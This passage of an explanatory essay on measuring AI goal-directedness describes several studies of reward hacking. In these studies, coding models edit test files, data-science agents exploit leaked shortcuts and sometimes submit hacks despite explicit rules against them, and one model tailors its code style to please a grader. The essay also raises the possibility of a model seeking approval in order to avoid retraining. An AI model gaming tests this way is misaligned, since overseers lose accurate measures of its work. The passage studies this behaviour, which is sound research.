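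Of the three candidate goals, only satisfying the grader the model believed it had fits both results. A model that aimed to do what OpenAI's leadership wanted would have kept its promise in the first condition and broken it in the second, but this model did the opposite. One that aimed only to finish the task or pass the tests would have broken its promise in both.

The method also detected reward hackers that Højmark and colleagues had not trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, and both had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour for comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. This matched Redwood's impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

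This is evidence that the hackers had learned more than a trick. The documents never mentioned editing test files, and a model that had learned only to edit them would have had no reason to start choosing between comprehensions and for-loops based on what it believed about the grader. That choice doesn't normally affect whether a program passes its tests.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of coding task they tested, because a model may seek reward in one context and not in another. Most of those tasks were short and simple. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run. They also compared only a few authorities, so one they left out, such as OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave, might influence the model more than the grader does.

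A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task. Chance differences between training runs are less likely to explain the largest gaps. The researchers repeated one experiment five times with an earlier version of the method, and the rates stayed within six points of each other, although the five runs shared most of their documents.

Even a large gap does not show why a model seeks the grader's approval. The model might seek approval for its own sake, or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further training that would change that goal. In either case, it would follow the grader's preferences while a grader is present.

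### Does hacking carry over to new tasks?

Under the perturbation test, an agent whose target is passing the grader should keep passing when the task or the loophole changes. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They then gave it new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution could not pass.

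On one set of these problems, the model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose only slightly on a second set, which used larger software projects, and on a collection of short tasks that openly stated an exploitable scoring rule. The model had already hacked often on the short tasks before the training. Even on the first set, it hacked in fewer than half of its attempts. In some of the other attempts, it may only have lacked the skill to hack, which would not be evidence of its target.

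Other comparisons also show that an agent prone to hacking may seldom do it. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, exploited the scoring in only 13.9% of cases on one benchmark, though this was far above DeepSeek-V3's 0.6%.

Examples can greatly change how often an agent hacks, without any further training. Hu and colleagues gave coding agents sample programs written by one of their reward hackers. Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 51.5% of its own programs after seeing three samples and in 84.9% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% in both cases. Samples from models that had received only part of the hackers' training led to almost no hacking. Whether Opus 4.7 passes a test for hacking therefore depends heavily on whether the perturbations include changing the examples.

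An agent can also score highly without hacking, so high scores and hacking need separate tests. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents data tables and asked them to write programs that predicted one column from the others. The agents could check their score on a public test as often as they liked. Each table contained a shortcut that could raise the public score but would not help on a hidden test.

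In the entity-overlap task, each person or device appeared in several rows and had a fixed quirk that the other columns did not reveal. A program could look up that quirk from earlier rows, but the hidden test contained only new people or devices. In the near-duplicate task, each public test row had near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the no-signal task, the answers were coin flips, so no honest method could beat guessing.

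Two language models judged whether each agent's final program was a reward hack, based on the program's scores on both tests and a record of the agent's actions. Across all tasks, they classified 57.1% of runs as hacking.

| Task | What an honest program can learn | Shortcut | Runs judged as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | Part of the pattern | Look up the same person or device | 82.5% |
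| Near-duplicates | Part of the pattern | Copy the answer from a matching row | 72.5% |
| No signal | Nothing | Fit the public test's answers | 16.3% |

If the target is hacking, the agents usually reach it on the first two tasks but rarely on the last. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked in at least 98% of its runs on each of the first two. The two judges put its rate on the no-signal task at 25% and 37%. Kimi K2.5 never hacked on the near-duplicate task, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs overall, so its low rate may reflect inactivity rather than a preference for honest work.

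If the target is a high score, some runs without hacking count as successes, because an honest program can do reasonably well on the first two tasks, especially with plenty of data. Across all three tasks, the hacking rate fell from 70.7% for tables with 100 rows to 47.9% for tables with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger tables make the honest pattern easier to find. An agent whose target was a good score would then have less need of the shortcut. The rate did not fall similarly on the entity-overlap task, perhaps because the shortcut remained the easiest way to score well.

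Getting the highest possible score is a harder target, and the agents often missed it. On the first two tasks, the shortcut could recover information that honest work could not, yet the judges found no hack in 17.5% of entity-overlap runs and 27.5% of near-duplicate runs. On the no-signal task, only a hack could produce a high score, but most runs ended with a program that did about as well as guessing. An agent that would do anything for a high score should have hacked there more often.

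That rate is low partly because of how the judges defined hacking. Agents often read the public test's answers and used them to compare possible programs, but the judges did not count this as hacking if the final program contained no leak and its hidden-test score was near chance. The judges also disagreed more on this task than on the other two. One found hacks in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%, both far below the rates on those tasks.

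The agents might instead have been aiming for the best score that the instructions allowed. The instructions forbade using the public test's answers except through the scoring program, which ruled out the most direct hack on the no-signal task. In half the runs, the instructions did not rule out looking up earlier rows for the same person or device, which a data analyst might consider a sensible use of the data.

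The other half of the runs tested this explanation by adding a rule to the prompt against shortcuts, explicitly including duplication and entity overlap. The overall hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the change, dropping from 62.2% to 37.8%, and four of the seven agents showed no significant change. When an agent hacked both with and without the rule, it questioned the validity of its method more often with the rule (26.5% of cases) than without it (9.7%), but still submitted the hack.

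## How does the verdict change when a different target is measured?

A perturbation test gives a pass or a fail, which suits an agent that walks through the wall every time but not a mouse that reaches the cheese in 71% of mazes. A numerical score can record how well each target fits the agent's behaviour. The observer can then keep the behaviour fixed, change the target, and measure the difference in score.

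*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better an observer predicts each action by assuming that the system is optimising a given target than by guessing at random.

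### How to calculate MEG

In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The observer first chooses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

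The observer then works out how a mouse with that utility function would behave. Assuming a perfect mouse would be too strict, since this one goes the wrong way a fifth of the time. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility a mouse could achieve, from always missing the cheese to always getting it. For each average, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how successful it is. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which explains the name.

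With a single decision, all these policies have the same form. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*β* × *u*), where *u* is the action's expected utility and *β* is called the rationality parameter. When *β* is 0, the mouse moves at random. A higher *β* makes it go to the cheese more reliably, and a negative *β* makes it tend to avoid the cheese. If *β* is ln 2, the weights for the two actions are 2 and ½, so the mouse goes to the cheese four times as often as it goes away, as the 80% mouse does.

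Finally, the observer scores the predictions. Each prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did. Predictions from the 80% policy average 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guesses average ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's MEG for the cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would be perfectly predictable, so its MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

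For any number of decisions, the formula is:

MEG(*π*, *U*) = max E[ Σ ( ln *π′*(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*) ) ]

*π* is the agent's actual policy and *U* is the utility function. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, where *d* is the action it takes, *s* is what it observes beforehand and *n* is the number of actions available. E averages over what happens when the agent follows *π*. The maximum is over the most random policies *π′*, one for each achievable average utility.

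An observer who suspects that the mouse cares about the cheese, but doesn't know in what way, can try every utility function that depends only on the cheese and keep the highest score. These functions effectively reduce to three, because the mouse can prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it or be indifferent.

An agent that acts at random scores 0, the minimum, for every target. The maximum is the sum of ln *n* over all decisions, so long tasks can produce much higher scores than short ones. Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, but it does change the result of a simpler scheme that borrows directly from inverse reinforcement learning. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, that scheme gives an average log-probability of −0.13. If the observer doubles all the utilities, the figure rises to −0.018, even though the mouse's behavior hasn't changed.

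Reversing the utility function makes no difference to MEG either. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 when the cheese is the target, because the cheese's position predicts the mouse's movements perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that an observer could give negative scores to agents that do worse than random, but leave the sign out for simplicity.

An agent also scores 0 for any outcome that it can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a mouse in a grid without cheese scores 0 for the cheese however it behaves, so a mouse that is searching hard gets the same score as one that isn't interested. They also imagine a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that the verdict depends on how the observer models the situation. If only ending up in the hole counts, the formula gives 0, because every policy achieves the same utility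 and the most random of them is plain guessing. If the route also counts, the score could be higher.

### Moving the coin in a two-choice game

A toy version of CoinRun, which does not come from MacDermott and colleagues, illustrates the arithmetic when the observer changes the target. Each level has no monsters and a coin at either the left or right end. The agent makes one choice per level, left or right, and always goes right, whatever it sees.

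If the coin is always on the right, the agent always gets it, and "coin" scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If the coin is on the right in 75% of levels, the agent goes towards it 75% of the time, and the score for "coin" is 0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25 + ln 2, or about 0.13. At 50%, the coin's position doesn't help predict what the agent does, and the score is 0. "Right end" scores about 0.69 in all three cases.

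The table adds a second agent, which always goes to the coin.

| Levels with the coin on the right | Always-right agent: "coin" | Always-right agent: "right end" | Coin-seeking agent: "coin" | Coin-seeking agent: "right end" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the coin never moves, the scores can't distinguish between the two targets or the two agents. In the bottom row, the always-right agent never gets the coin but still scores 0.69 with the coin as the target, because the score doesn't distinguish seeking the coin from avoiding it.

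The 0.13 is also easy to misread, because a score for one target means little until the observer has scored the alternatives. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the target and not acting at random. Over 20 levels, 15 of which have the coin on the right, the "coin" hypothesis makes the agent's choices about 14 times as probable as random guessing does, even though this agent ignores the coin completely. The "right end" hypothesis makes the same choices about a million times as probable as random guessing does.

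The always-right agent follows the same rule in every row, so its score for the coin changes only because the levels do. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG only measures how well a target predicts behaviour in the situations the agent actually meets, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different places. They suggest that deliberately changing the situation might separate true goals from targets that fit by coincidence, but leave this to future work.

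### When a narrower target fits better

In a larger game, the best-fitting target may be one that nobody had in mind. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without going over the cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it up an extra square. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

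They enlarged the goal from one square to a region extending two, three or four squares along the top row and down the last column. For each size, they calculated an optimal policy and measured its MEG for the true reward. They then trained a small neural network, with only the agent's position as input, to find the utility function that best predicted the same policy.

| Length of the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best target found |
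|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The agent was optimal for the true reward in every row, but its score for that reward fell by about half as the goal grew. More policies do well when the goal is large, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy by accident, so it predicts the agent's path better. In the first row, the search's score was slightly lower than the true reward's because the search can miss the best utility function, so its scores are only lower bounds.

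The policy solved a problem in which all the goal squares were worth the same. Going past the nearest squares gained nothing, so the policy's behaviour could not provide evidence for the wider target. An observer who took the highest-scoring target to be the agent's goal would wrongly conclude that the goal was only the nearest squares.

Mistakes also affect the two scores differently. In another experiment, an agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4 for the true reward but still scored 26.1 for the best target found. At 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. One likely reason for the difference is that the most-random policies behind the predictions make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else.

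A low score can therefore come from a lack of ability as well as a lack of interest. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a different measure, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, that tries to separate the two. It estimates what an agent is able to do and compares the agent's behaviour with the best that those abilities allow. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, this measure is distinct from performance when applied to language models and gives similar results across tasks.

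### Passing the tests or receiving the reward

With reward hackers, one candidate target often causes another. For example, a coding agent's program produces test results, which produce a reward. MacDermott and colleagues proved a theorem that covers this case.

Let *D* be the agent's decisions, *S* an intermediate outcome and *T* a final one. Suppose *S* carries all of the agent's influence on *T*, so that an observer who knows *S* learns nothing more about *T* from knowing *D*. Then:

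MEG for *T* ≤ MEG for *S*

Each side is the highest score that any utility function over that outcome can achieve. The agent must look at least as directed at the intermediate outcome as at the final one.

To prove this, they take any utility function over *T* and construct a matching one over *S* by giving each value of *S* the average utility of the final outcomes that follow from it. The agent's policy doesn't affect how often each final outcome follows from a given value of *S*, so every policy achieves the same average utility under both functions. The observer can therefore derive from *S* every prediction available from *T*, and possibly others, so the best prediction from *S* is at least as good as the best from *T*.

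If the grader bases the reward only on the test results, the agent must appear at least as directed at those results as at the reward. The two targets tie if the only possible results are pass and fail and a pass always earns the reward. They still tie if an unreliable grader rewards 90% of passes and 10% of failures, because the expected reward still increases linearly with the pass rate. If *S* is the full list of individual results, it can score higher than the reward. For example, an agent might reliably pass the same three tests out of ten, and a preference about particular tests would predict this much better than a reward for passing all ten.

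If a program affects the reward only through its test results, "receiving reward" can't outscore "passing the tests" however many runs are observed, even for an agent that cares only about reward. The observer needs a case where reward also depends on something else, such as the Python style in Højmark and colleagues' experiments. The theorem then doesn't apply, and a model that changes its style to suit the grader can score higher for reward than for passing.

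The theorem also applies to the toy game when the coin never moves. The agent's final position then determines whether it gets the coin, so position must score at least as high as the coin. Once the coin moves, its location affects both the coin-seeking agent's choice and whether a position gets the coin, so the theorem's condition fails. The coin can then outscore the right end, as the middle rows of the table show.

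### Does every system pass for some target?

If observers may choose any target, they can always find one that fits. Hubinger and colleagues' brick, whose objective is to behave exactly as it does, is the extreme case. Under MEG, every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same situation) gets the maximum score if the target can be the agent's own actions and the utility functions can be complicated enough. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how directed a language model is at the text it writes would therefore not be very informative.

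The toy game has four deterministic policies: always go right, always go left, go to the coin, and go away from the coin. If a utility function may depend on both where the coin was and where the agent ended up, then for each policy some utility function rewards exactly what that policy does for each coin position. All four policies then score 0.69, so the score no longer distinguishes the always-right agent from the coin-seeking agent.

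*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that for any policy in any standard environment, some reward function makes that policy optimal. The function only has to give higher reward to actions the policy sometimes takes than to those it never takes. If the policy is deterministic, such a function makes it the only optimal policy.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, let the observer choose the agent's beliefs as well as its goal. They imagine a theorist who knows how a robot would respond to any sequence of inputs. The theorist proposes an event that counts as success and an environment that the robot supposedly believes it is in. The proposal is permissible if the robot's behaviour maximises the chance of at least one success in that environment, which may be nothing like the real one.

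Every system has at least one permissible proposal, though it may be trivial, because any behaviour is optimal for a goal that can never be achieved. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) proves that a system is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal system for some combination of goal and environment. Such a combination predicts everything the system does, and the same system usually has many of them.

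Random behaviour can also be uniquely optimal if the observer compares the agent only with others that share its limitations. The standard example is a driver who must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have already passed one. Both fixed rules fail, since always turning off takes the first exit and never turning off misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver with this limitation can do.

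These results guarantee only that some target fits the behaviour. The agent that always moves right still scores 0 for the coin when the coin is equally likely to be at either end. The problem arises when the observer can look for a target after seeing the behaviour.

MacDermott and colleagues respond by limiting what the target can include. In CliffWorld, their utility functions covered the agent's position but not its actions. A policy that moved at random 90% of the time then scored about 0.09 even for the best target found, so the measure does not give every policy a high score. This restriction is less effective in the toy game, where the agent's final position reveals its only action. Ending at the right is almost the same target as going right, so the always-right agent gets the maximum score for it. MacDermott and colleagues also mention penalising complicated utility functions, but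 the observer would then have to decide what counts as complicated.

An agent can look aimless if the observer limits the target and leaves out the thing the agent is pursuing. The verdict also depends on the target's level of detail. Rajcic and Søgaard wonder how anyone could separate the goal of eating cheese from the goals of eating this piece of cheese or staving off hunger. MacDermott and colleagues accept that scores can change when the observer replaces a yes-or-no outcome with a finer one. They recommend treating MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score does not rule out a goal.

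### Comparing a goal with a plain rule

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) accept that an observer can describe any system as pursuing a goal, but ask whether that description predicts the system's behaviour better than a plain rule does. They call a system an agent if the observer describes it by what it optimises, and a device if the observer describes it by how it responds to each input.

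Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path directly, while saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". A goal is more useful for describing the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal, while its policy network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

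Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn this into a test. They give each goal a prior weight and calculate *A*, the weighted average probability of the observed movements across the goals. They calculate *B* in the same way across the rules. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is *A* / (*A* + *B*).

This answers the brick objection because a set of hypotheses that can fit anything must spread its probability thinly. The goal of doing exactly what the system did would fit perfectly, but it would have a low prior probability because the prior is divided among a vast number of equally arbitrary goals.

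They tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A rule could depend only on the type of square in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move, which still allows about 280 trillion deterministic rules. There were just four goals, one for each balloon. The experimenter steered the triangle, so the movements did not come from a trained policy. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction.

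| Movement | Plain rule | Goal | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Rule |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Goal |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Goal |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Rule |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Rule, by a small margin |

The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so small differences between them correspond to large ratios of probabilities. For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the gap of 6.9 means that its path was more than 900 times as probable under the goals as under the rules.

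The verdict on the wall-follower depends partly on which goals were listed. Orseau and colleagues say that a simple rule removes the temptation to describe it as wanting to avoid walls. They may be right, but their calculation did not test this, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. The result shows only that a rule predicts the path better than the assumption that the agent wants a balloon.

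In a further run, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before arriving. When the observer assumed a single fixed goal, the goal description scored 92.1, worse than the rules' 64.5, so the triangle counted as a device. When the observer allowed the goal to change occasionally, the goal description scored 30.3, much better than the rules, so the triangle counted as an agent even though its path was the same.

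The prior weights can also decide the result. In a more general version of the test, Orseau and colleagues consider weights that penalise rules for taking a long time to compute. The test might then always favour goals, because it doesn't count the time an agent needs to work out its best actions. To compensate, the researchers propose penalising goals too. They call the final probability subjective because it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

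Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid listing goals by drawing reward functions at random. Their score for a policy is a ratio:

*G*(*π*) = P(*π* | near-optimal for a random reward) / P(*π* | random policy)

Every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, but some are near-optimal for many more rewards than others and so get a higher ratio. The researchers generated 10,000 small environments and trained a program to distinguish policies that were solutions from random ones. The best clue was whether the policy kept the agent where it was. Policies that the program rated as more goal-directed stayed put less and could reach more places.

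This measure doesn't require a named target to separate purposeful from aimless movement, so it can't help an observer decide whether the CoinRun agent is heading for the coin or the end of the level.

### Testing for goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use the agents and devices framework to define goal misgeneralization formally. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its actions there are, on average, more probable under the collection of goals than under the collection of rules. The low reward shows that the policy has failed, and the comparison shows whether it has kept its skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each goal in the collection, so the observer doesn't have to pick one in advance.

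The check of the definition used scripts that generated four types of movement on a 20-by-20 grid. In the training condition, the script took the shortest path to a fixed goal square. For goal misgeneralization, it took the shortest path to that same square even though the goal had moved. For a capability failure, it started from a new square and wandered at random, but if it crossed the original route, it followed that route from then on. For robust behavior, it went to the goal wherever the goal was.

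| Type of movement | Plain rule | Goal | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training condition | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Failure of capability | 69 | 72 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean better predictions. The test classified all four types as intended. It distinguished a policy that goes skilfully to the wrong place from one that is lost, even though both miss the goal.

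Identifying the script's goal was easier in this set-up than it would be with a trained network. Langosco and colleagues supplied the list of goals, which contained every accessible square and the goal's actual location. The misgeneralizing script was heading for one of those squares, so the list included the right answer, though it did not include "go as far right as possible".

The rules also used less information than the goals. A rule could respond only to the type of square in front, while a policy pursuing a goal could use its row and column. A rule that could also use position could have sent the script to the old goal square from anywhere, which might have narrowed the gap. But such a rule would need an entry for every square the script might visit, so the probability would also have been divided among more possible rules.

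Langosco and colleagues did not run this test on the CoinRun policy. They acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose sensible prior weights for goals, and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments. Even with unlimited computing power, the test could not distinguish "reach the end of the level" from "move right" on levels that run from left to right. The relative probability of the two goals would stay where the observer had set it at the start.

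## If the verdict depends on the target, does the observer decide it?

In CoinRun levels that run from left to right, one observer can say that the agent is heading for the end of the level and another that it is moving right. Nothing the agent does will contradict either of them. It is tempting to conclude that the agent's goal is whatever the observer says it is. The argument has four steps:

1. The perturbation test gives a verdict only once somebody has named a target.
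2. Nothing in the agent's behaviour names one.
3. So the observer has to name it.
4. So goal-directedness is observer-relative, and two observers can give different answers without either being wrong.

The first three steps show at most that the verdict depends on the target. Birmingham is north of London and south of Leeds, so whether it is to the north depends on where you start, but everyone who names the same starting point gets the same answer. The conclusion in step 4 follows only if judging an agent's goal is instead like judging whether a soup is too salty, where two people can taste the same soup, disagree and both be right.

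### Frames, borders and cheese

David Abel and colleagues defend this conclusion for agency as a whole in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They hold that nobody can say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame, which consists of the system's boundary and the other points of reference described earlier. They consider this choice arbitrary. To illustrate the choice of boundary, they borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

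An observer can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward function that gives zero for everything also fits any behaviour, because no action earns more than another. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a principle that doesn't come from the behaviour, such as a preference for simple reward functions.

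Some principles for choosing a frame may still be better than others. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which are defensible, and they want researchers to compare them. They also describe their argument as purely philosophical so far, with no formal definition of a frame. And something can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking forwards through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the platform, but two people who measure from the platform will get the same speed.

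Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, compares observers to tailors, who create agents by deciding where their borders lie. In goal-directed behaviour, many starting states lead to a few final ones, as when a football ends up in the net from anywhere in the stadium. The laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting state must still exist somewhere the observer isn't looking, such as the players' memories. Whether a goal appears therefore depends on what the observer counts as part of the system.

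Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through only from right to left, so they all end up on the left wherever they start. An observer who leaves the demon out of the system sees a gas that reliably gathers on one side, and can say that the gas "wants" to shrink. An observer who includes the demon finds that its memory still records where each molecule started. The system as a whole has lost no information, so this observer has no grounds for attributing a goal to it.

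Samengo concludes that purposeful agents are mental constructs of observers, but doesn't think that observers can construct whatever they like. They have to check that many starting points lead to the same few endings, so a single car journey doesn't show that the car drives itself. If the demon doesn't work at weekends, anyone who says that the gas wants to shrink will predict its behavior badly on those days. Samengo also asks whether increasingly sophisticated agents depend only on the observer's creativity, and answers that the "merits are shared".

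The two observers of the gas don't contradict each other, either. Anyone who leaves out the demon will see the gas gather on the left, and anyone who includes the demon will find the record in its memory.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more concerned with how finely the observer should specify the target. If a mouse heads for a piece of cheese, would it go for a replacement? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only later? Would it have obtained the cheese if somebody gave it legal rights to the cheese? More generally, suppose one goal is a state of the world described by the statements *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and another goal adds one more statement, *p*ₙ₊₁. Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which goal a system is directed at unless somebody has already defined the goals precisely, and they think such definitions are impractical outside toy examples.

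They hold that a measurement of goal-directedness shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They accept several interpretations of the same behaviour as equally valid, provided that each predicts successfully in its own context. They want researchers to keep using the measurements where the assumptions behind them are reasonable, and to state those assumptions.

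Those assumptions can matter a great deal. In another of their examples, two mice can smell the same cheese and see each other's choices. If one moves away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing to mislead its rival. An observer who models each mouse as if it were alone cannot represent a bluff.

Still, an experiment could answer many of the questions about the cheese. If someone swaps the piece for another, the mouse will either go for the new one or not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran this kind of test when they gave an agent a choice between a yellow gem and a green line. The question about legal rights is harder to test, because it is difficult to think of anything the mouse would do differently depending on the answer.

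A psychological argument also supports the observer's role. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) asks what a tadpole turning into a frog has in common with a salmon returning to its home stream. Each process reliably reaches an endpoint, but understanding how one works doesn't help explain the other. People also tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps we group such processes together only because they all look to us like the work of someone with an aim. Okasha treats this as one of two serious options. The other is that goal-directed processes share something internal, such as a representation of the goal.

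Even if people are prone to see purposes, experiments can show when they are wrong. Portia spiders detour around obstacles while hunting and seem to plan the route beforehand. According to Okasha, experiments found that they choose each direction by a simple rule based on horizontal lines in their field of vision. The spiders reach their prey despite obstacles, so they pass a test for that target, but an observer who credited them with a plan was wrong.

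### The intentional stance

jbkjr and Langosco, who first reported the CoinRun results, took their notion of goals from Dennett. In their 2021 report, they treated the agent's behavioural objective as equivalent to a goal under the "intentional stance". They explained that people already think about other systems' intentions this way, and that a formal definition was beyond their project's scope.

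For Dennett, a stance is a strategy for predicting what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance towards the CoinRun agent tries to predict its next move from the electrical state of the computer. An observer who takes the design stance relies on how the program is supposed to work. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the agent as having beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. This observer can predict a great deal from the short description "It wants to reach the end and knows that monsters are dangerous."

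As Okasha explains Dennett's view, the question is whether it is useful to take the intentional stance, and there is no further question about whether the behaviour really comes from beliefs and desires. This can sound as if the observer decides, because different people find different things useful.

Dennett resisted the conclusion that the observer decides. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he argued that a pattern in data is real if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing every point, whether or not anyone has found it. "Avoids hazards and goes to the end of the level" is much shorter than a list of every move the agent made in thousands of levels. "Goes to the coin" is just as short, but it needs a long list of exceptions.

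Relativists can draw on the same paper. Dennett pointed out that two people may find different patterns in the same noisy data, because one accepts more exceptions to get a simpler description. Both may predict well enough for their purposes, and there may be no deeper fact about which pattern is the real one.

For example, always predicting that the maze-solving mouse will reach the cheese is simpler than using Mini and colleagues' three distances, but it is wrong more often. An observer in a hurry might reasonably prefer the simpler prediction, while a researcher would want the more accurate one. They would still agree about where the mouse went and how often each prediction failed, so they are choosing between descriptions of the same behavior.

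### An old dispute about torpedoes

Cyberneticists and philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1940s. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. That work led to a short paper that Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls central to the foundation of the new field.

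In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. It admits that this wording is vague but rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition, whereas a torpedo that seeks its target is intrinsically purposeful. The paper also holds that the purpose of a person's voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. Someone who decides to lift a glass of water to their mouth chooses that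 result and doesn't separately command each muscle.

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined purpose by what an observer may say, but then treated the torpedo's purpose as a fact about the torpedo. The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He took "correlation" in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, almost any final condition would qualify as a goal. Taylor also suggested that identifying an inanimate object's goal is difficult without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, we might say that the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship only because we know what torpedoes are for.

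Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* in reply to Taylor, who they said objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes the reply's example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if a mechanism were steering instead of a person. Tugby recounts another of their examples, a weapon that hunts innocent victims although its designer never intended it to. The designer's purpose can't be what makes those people the target.

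CoinRun is a harmless version of the weapon example. The designers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the agent ran past it. As with the yellow gem, whether we call this "goal misgeneralization" depends on what the designers wanted, but the agent's behaviour doesn't.

Another objection is that if an observer identifies a system's goal by watching it succeed, it is unclear what goal to assign to a system that always fails. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, traces this objection to several writers, including Israel Scheffler in 1959. In a 1963 book, Scheffler called part of the problem the "difficulty of multiple goals" and gave the example of a cat at a mousehole.

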